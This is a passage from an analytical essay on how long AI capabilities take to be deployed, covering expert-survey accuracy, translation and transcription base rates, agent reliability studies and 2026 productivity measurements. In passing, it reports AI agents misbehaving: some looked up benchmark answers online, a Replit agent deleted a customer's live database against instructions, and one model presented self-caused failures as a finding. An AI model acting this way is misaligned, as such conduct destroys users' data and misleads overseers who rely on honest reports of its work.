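| Translation | 2024 | 2027 | No | Yes |
| Transcription | 2024 | 2027 | Yes | Probably |
| Telephone banking | 2024 | 2027 | No | Unclear |

The 2022 dates come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, and the February 2023 verdicts come from Levermore (2023), who graded all 32 tasks. The 2026 verdicts are based on the evidence about each technology. In the 2025 translation contest, the best machines outscored a human translator into Czech and Chinese and came within two points of one in Egyptian Arabic. Those translators were meant to be professionals, a higher standard than the survey's untrained bilingual. Microsoft's system had already beaten non-professional translators on Chinese news in 2018. The 2016 forecast for translation was therefore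 about right, perhaps a little late, and the 2022 forecast was at least two years too late.

The telephone banking forecast is the most likely to have failed. Respondents whom Grace's group asked for dates, rather than for probabilities in given years, gave it a 90% chance within ten years, according to the medians Levermore lists. That period ended in mid-2026. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew job cuts tied to its voice bot, which suggests that the bot fell short. But the question was whether one of the best-resourced laboratories could build such a system within a year, and a bank's own bot may be far from the best such a laboratory could do.

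Levermore used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and averages the squares. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 32 forecasts together scored 0.21, which is only slightly better.

The three language tasks did worse. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the respondents had given, which left all three at 10% for early 2023. The two tasks that had not been achieved contribute 0.01 each, and transcription, which he judged had been achieved, contributes 0.81, for an average of 0.28.

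That score depends heavily on judgments about which tasks had been reached. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, an online version of Levermore's analysis, leaned the other way on both tasks, counting translation as reached and transcription as not. Swapping the two leaves the average at 0.28. The average would be 0.54 if both had been reached and 0.01 if neither had. It also covers only three questions, which are too few to judge anyone's forecasting accuracy.

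In the medians Alexander compares, which come from the date question alone, the expected date in the 2016 survey was 2023 for translation, 2022 for telephone banking and 2026 for transcription. In the 2022 survey it was 2027 for all three, five years away. The expected date had therefore moved back by four years for translation, five for telephone banking and one for transcription.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a medium-hard problem, regardless of when they were asked. The strongest evidence is that they gave future dates for tasks machines had already done. In 2022 they expected a program to beat top poker players in 2027, although one had done so in 2019. They also predicted that five tasks were four to ten years away, and ChatGPT performed them three months after the survey. A five-year forecast from such a survey may reflect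 little more than respondents' sense that the task is difficult but possible.

The 2023 forecasts moved earlier again on 21 of the 32 tasks. A chart in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025) places all three language tasks before fine-tuning a language model without human help, which respondents gave an even chance of happening by 2028. Among respondents who gave dates, transcription was the only one of the three to move by a statistically significant amount, about 2.7 years earlier. ChatGPT's release presumably contributed to the general shift.

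Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Half the respondents in 2023 gave the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and half gave its chance of happening by fixed years. For machines outperforming people at every task, the first group's answers put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

### Feasibility and deployment

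Even perfectly accurate answers to these surveys would not predict when systems are deployed. Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible if a top laboratory could build a system for it within a year, and told respondents to ignore whether anyone would choose to. The respondents' forecast for translation was good, yet in 2026 American clinics still needed a person to review critical translations. The forecast date for feasibility should therefore be treated as the start of a deployment lag.

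Some respondents may have already included a deployment lag in their forecasts. In 2023, the survey's respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. In the survey's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may have read the question about occupations as being about adoption, despite instructions to consider only feasibility. If so, the 69-year gap is an implied deployment lag, and it is very long compared with most of the cases above. The researchers do not know what caused the gap, and the order of the questions may explain much of it.

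More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress in AI capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best system to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. A model reached that score on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

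*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, reports that participants in a 2025 forecasting survey were about right on benchmarks overall but underestimated AI companies' revenue. Revenue is closer to deployment than benchmark scores are, so that error is a reason not to add a long lag automatically.

### Steps for a forecaster

1. Write the end point so that a stranger could check it. "AI will replace translators" fails this test. "By the end of 2036, American health programs may give patients machine translations of discharge instructions that no person has reviewed" passes.
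2. Choose the start point before doing any arithmetic, and write down the reason. A change of method or the start of a funded project is a better choice than the latest impressive result.
3. List past cases with similar start and end points, including abandoned projects and cases still open. Note how each case got onto the list.
4. Divide the end points reached by the years at risk. Invert the result to get V, the number of years per end point.
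5. Calculate m / (V + T + m). For general transcription without review, the other nine cases give V = 25.1. Counting ten years from Microsoft's 2016 claim, the chance by the end of 2036 is 10/45.1, or 22%.
6. Repeat the calculation with another defensible start point and another set of cases, and report the range. If the answers differ by more than a factor of two, the choice of cases is driving the forecast, and the forecaster should argue for that choice openly.
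7. Treat legal obstacles separately. If software has a 90% chance of being good enough by the deadline, and the rule that requires a human reviewer has a 25% chance of ending by then, the chance of both is about 23%, assuming that they are independent. They may not be, since better software makes it easier to argue for changing the rule.
8. Use expert surveys to date feasibility, checking whether earlier rounds of the same survey moved back as time passed.
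9. Add a year to T every year that the event fails to occur. This changes the forecast slowly. For general translation, counted from 2018, the chance of arrival within ten years would fall only from 23% to 21% if nothing had happened by the end of 2031. News about the obstacle itself, such as a regulator dropping its review requirement, should move the forecast much further than five quiet years.

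## Do these lags apply to current AI systems?

The base rates come from machines that each did one task. NTT's service answered bank customers, and METEO translated weather bulletins. The leading AI systems of 2026 can do both, and they also write software. Whether the old lags apply to them depends on which causes of delay these wider abilities remove.

### Reasons to expect the old lags

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the development and spread of AI into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the product's spread through society, which may require changes to firms, habits and laws. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits, so faster invention does little to speed up diffusion,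 and that AI's largest economic effects will take decades.

Their evidence is strongest for decisions that can badly hurt someone. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting which offenders will commit another crime, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already caught.

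They also point to slow change in ordinary businesses. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened. Large gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines.

Personal computers also took years to raise productivity. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an analysis by Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs, who compared industries after PCs went on sale in 1981. Computing slightly reduced productivity for the first four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in the twelfth, at about 0.6 percentage points. Each dollar spent on hardware needed at least $1.70 of spending on software, data and reorganization, and companies did not step up the reorganization until the mid-1990s. If ChatGPT's release in 2022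 corresponds to 1981, the gains would become statistically significant around 2030 and peak around 2034.

However, productivity is a late end point. A firm could have used PCs dependably for years before its output per hour rose, so Peng's dates are a better guide to when AI will change the economy than to when people will rely on it.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely. His main example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Commercial versions were on sale about 15 years later, a free version called Linux appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux in 2012. The 2012 date makes the lag look especially long, because Microsoft sold a competing system and had a reason to adopt Linux late.

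Brooks's example of self-driving cars is better. In 1987 he attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. Fortune reported in November 2026, 39 years after that talk, that Waymo, the leading American operator, was giving more than half a million rides a week. Brooks expects a technology to need more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

### How dependable AI agents are

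An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or changing a booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents had become more dependable as they became more accurate. It used 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025.

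The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, simulated airline customers ask for refunds and changes to bookings. The researchers kept 26 of its 50 tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Each agent tried every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail 20% of the time. They used twelve metrics, divided into four groups.

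| Group | What the metrics compare | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four metrics) | Results, choice of actions, order of actions and cost across the five runs | Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another run |
| Robustness (three) | Accuracy after tool failures, format changes or rewording, against normal accuracy | Tool failures did little harm, but rewording hurt many models |
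| Predictability (three) | The agent's stated confidence against its actual success | Confidence came closer to the average success rate, but was a poor guide to which answers were wrong |
| Safety (two) | How often agents broke rules, and how seriously | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases. The overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

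The difference between accuracy and reliability matters because it affects how much of a system's work people must check. Suppose two agents each fail 20% of tasks. If the first always fails the same kinds of task, its operator can give those to people, as METEO passed unusual sentences to translators. If the second fails unpredictably, someone has to check everything. *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the research by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reports that on one test most models did no better than chance at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones.

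Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. The tracker does not cover the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the fall of 2026.

The researchers have also corrected two mistakes. Their first consistency formula scored a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs now scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. They also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers in a file on the test system or in copies online, and that some had gone directly to the online copies, so some of the earlier GAIA accuracy scores were probably too high.

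The tracker's own figures suggest that the slow rise in reliability is partly a result of how the researchers built the score.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The overall score averages the last three rows. Robustness was already close to its maximum for the least accurate agent, so it had almost no room to improve, while predictability nearly doubled. But given one task it had solved and one it had failed, the most accurate agent was more confident about the solved one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An operator could not use such confidence scores to decide which results to send to a person, as NYNEX did with telephone numbers.

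### Reasons to expect shorter lags

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that the sepsis tool is a poor guide because a hospital had to buy it, connect it to its systems and train its staff, while a doctor can just open ChatGPT. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious.

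These figures are good evidence that people quickly adopt AI as an assistant. They are weaker evidence about dependable use without human checks, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for problems in a treatment plan still decides on the treatment.

The AI Futures Project is right that general models remove much of the work of setting up a system. TAUM-AVIATION needed a new dictionary for every subject, whereas the same language model can translate hydraulics and electronics manuals. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that language models have made a translation program relatively trivial to develop. Delivery is also faster, because any company that sells software over the internet can now add a new model for its existing users, as Google did with neural translation.

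In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) raises a different objection, that forecasts based on what AI can already do have failed repeatedly. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers would do best at problems a programmer could specify, but neural networks soon handled many problems that nobody had specified. A 2016 magazine table of what AI could do did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

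Erdil's main target is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise American output by about 0.7% over ten years. A simplified version of the calculation multiplies three numbers:

20% of tasks exposed to AI × 23% of those worth automating × 17.6% gain on each = 0.8%

The 23% comes from the research behind the Brookings article and assumes custom-built systems. The answer becomes 3.1% with the same research's upper figure of 88%, which assumes one supplier serves a whole industry. Erdil objects mainly to the 20%, because he expects AI to become able to do many tasks that it currently can't.

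He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does with some competence. Translation and transcription have been in that group for years, so his argument only slightly weakens their base rates. The argument matters more for tasks like scientific research, where a forecaster in 2020 would have had almost no record to extrapolate. He is also forecasting what AI will be able to do, and a capable system still has to be put into use.

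The AI Futures Project's most important claim is that AI will speed up its own development. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. In 2025, the group expected these companies to reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, within two to ten years. It also expected that the resulting models could help remove other obstacles, such as slow bureaucracies. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about the last step. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that a system cannot remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design, and mention that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. Similarly, better recording equipment did not change the law against using it in California's courts.

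### Software writing, the fastest case

Programming is the best counterexample to the long lags. In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a program that suggests code as people type. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 survey in which 62% of programmers used AI to help write code. AI assistance therefore reached most programmers within about three years.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. It measured a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

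By 2026 engineers were using agents to rewrite whole programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published by Jarred Sumner in July, describes how he moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising the agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, published by Engineer's Codex in November, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI bill was about $120,000, or at most 15 cents a line.

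The Bun rewrite covered about 48,600 lines a day. Reading them all in an eight-hour day would have left 0.6 seconds per line, so the code must have been checked mainly by running the new program and comparing its behavior with the old one's. Translators have no equivalent check, because an error in a Somali sentence has no effect until a patient acts on it.

Software has other advantages. No law requires a person to write or approve most programs, the work is already on a computer, and programmers can usually undo a mistake before it reaches a customer. But mistakes that do reach customers can cause serious damage. In July 2025, an agent from Replit deleted a customer's entire live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

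The effect on programmers' jobs is harder to date. Lichtenberg reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is shrinking by more than 4% a year. That figure covers many occupations besides programming and doesn't separate AI from other causes of weak hiring. The engineers in both rewrites kept their jobs, and GitHub's rewrite might never have happened at the old price. Similarly, METEO did work that the Canadian government had never paid people to do.

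### Measurements from late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how often OpenAI's agents finished research tasks unaided. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates.

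| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | No figure | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | No figure | 25% |

The last row is also software, so not all programming is easy for agents. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

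Success rates that double in seven months could still be far from dependable. Rabanser and colleagues think that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach this level, partly because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the last.

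OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how long that would take. On the two-to-four-hour tasks, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from 23/77, or 0.30, to 46/54, or 0.85, a factor of 2.85 in seven months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, each tenfold cut in failures would take about 15 months.

| Success rate | When agents would reach it |
|---|---|
| 90% | Early 2028 |
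| 99% | Mid-2029 |
| 99.9% | Fall 2030 |

Two measurements are a weak basis for a trend. Researchers may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, which would mean the agents improved faster than measured. Some research tasks may also have goals too vague for any agent to satisfy 99% of the time. But by this calculation, the technical delay could be about four years even under the skeptics' assumption about difficulty, compared with an average of 14 years for the finished cases in speech and translation.

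Cost could delay wider use. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest users at $23,000 a day. Few employers would spend that much on work a person does for $60,000 a year, but prices may fall, and ordinary office tasks need far less computing.

Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key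 finding. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

The tests in November included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a gap that could not have been predicted from Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, where the two were nearly tied.

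Partial scores like these don't show how soon AI will take over a task. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates it. When a model meets 82% of the requirements on a report, someone still has to find and fix the rest, so the model may save little work until its score is close to 100%, and a lot soon afterward.

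METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, has the best evidence on whether AI speeds its own development. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

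Faster research shortens only part of a lag. Suppose that at the old pace of research, a task would have needed nine years of technical progress and then three years for laws and organizations to adapt. Doubling the pace would cut the total from 12 years to seven and a half. Doubling it again would cut the total to five and a quarter, but faster research alone could not bring it below three.

### Which causes of delay remain

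The causes of delay in speech recognition and translation have weakened by very different amounts.

| Cause of past delays | What has changed | Where it still causes delay |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that people had to write down, and scarce data | One model learns many subjects from general text | Small languages, and know-how that a firm has never recorded |
| Setup costs and cheap labor | Suppliers spread the cost of a model over millions of users | Long agent runs that compete with low-paid work |
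| Errors that multiply over many steps | Agents can try again when a test fails | Long tasks that have no test |
| Cost of checking | Programs can check code | Translations, designs and research, which a person has to read |
| Errors that nobody can pick out | Stated confidence is closer to average accuracy | Most work that has no automatic test |
| Inputs that the tests left out | Models accept almost any wording | Reworded instructions, noisy recordings, unusual requests |
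| Laws and responsibility for mistakes | Very little | Medicine, courts and official documents |
| Reorganizing the work | Individuals can start without their employer | Firms that have to redesign jobs, and work done in person |

Most of these causes of delay are now weak for computer tasks that can be tested automatically. The two-year lag for neural translation and the three-year lag for programming are better precedents for these tasks than the decades between Audrey and telephone banking. A forecaster should still check how good the test is, because an agent can pass a poor test with bad work.

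AI can spread almost as fast when a person reviews its output, but the time spent reviewing limits the savings. Examples include doctors' use of ChatGPT, post-editing of machine translation, and the early years of drafting software in medical transcription.

Errors that nobody can spot are now the main technical obstacle to using AI output unchecked when mistakes have serious consequences, and general models have done little to solve this problem. Critical medical translation faces both this problem and a legal one, so the long lags are still relevant to it even though the software improves every few months.

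Many jobs include work that no language model does. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the newest Claude model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. For example, court reporters also ask witnesses to repeat answers, and interpreters calm frightened patients.

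Narayanan and Kapoor have moved some way toward their critics. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and treat recursive self-improvement as a possibility to test. Their first results are negative, since expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, which matches the differences in Epoch's and OpenAI's results.

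They still expect human and organizational change to set the pace, but they now put more weight on reforming the institutions responsible. For example, AI may help to discover new medicines much sooner than they can get through clinical trials. They think forecasters should account for that delay but also ask whether regulators could make the trials faster. They also criticize resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

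If such reforms succeed, some lags will shorten for reasons unrelated to better models. New rules can also lengthen lags. The American requirement for human review of critical health translations dates from 2024, seven years after most free translation on the web had switched to neural networks.
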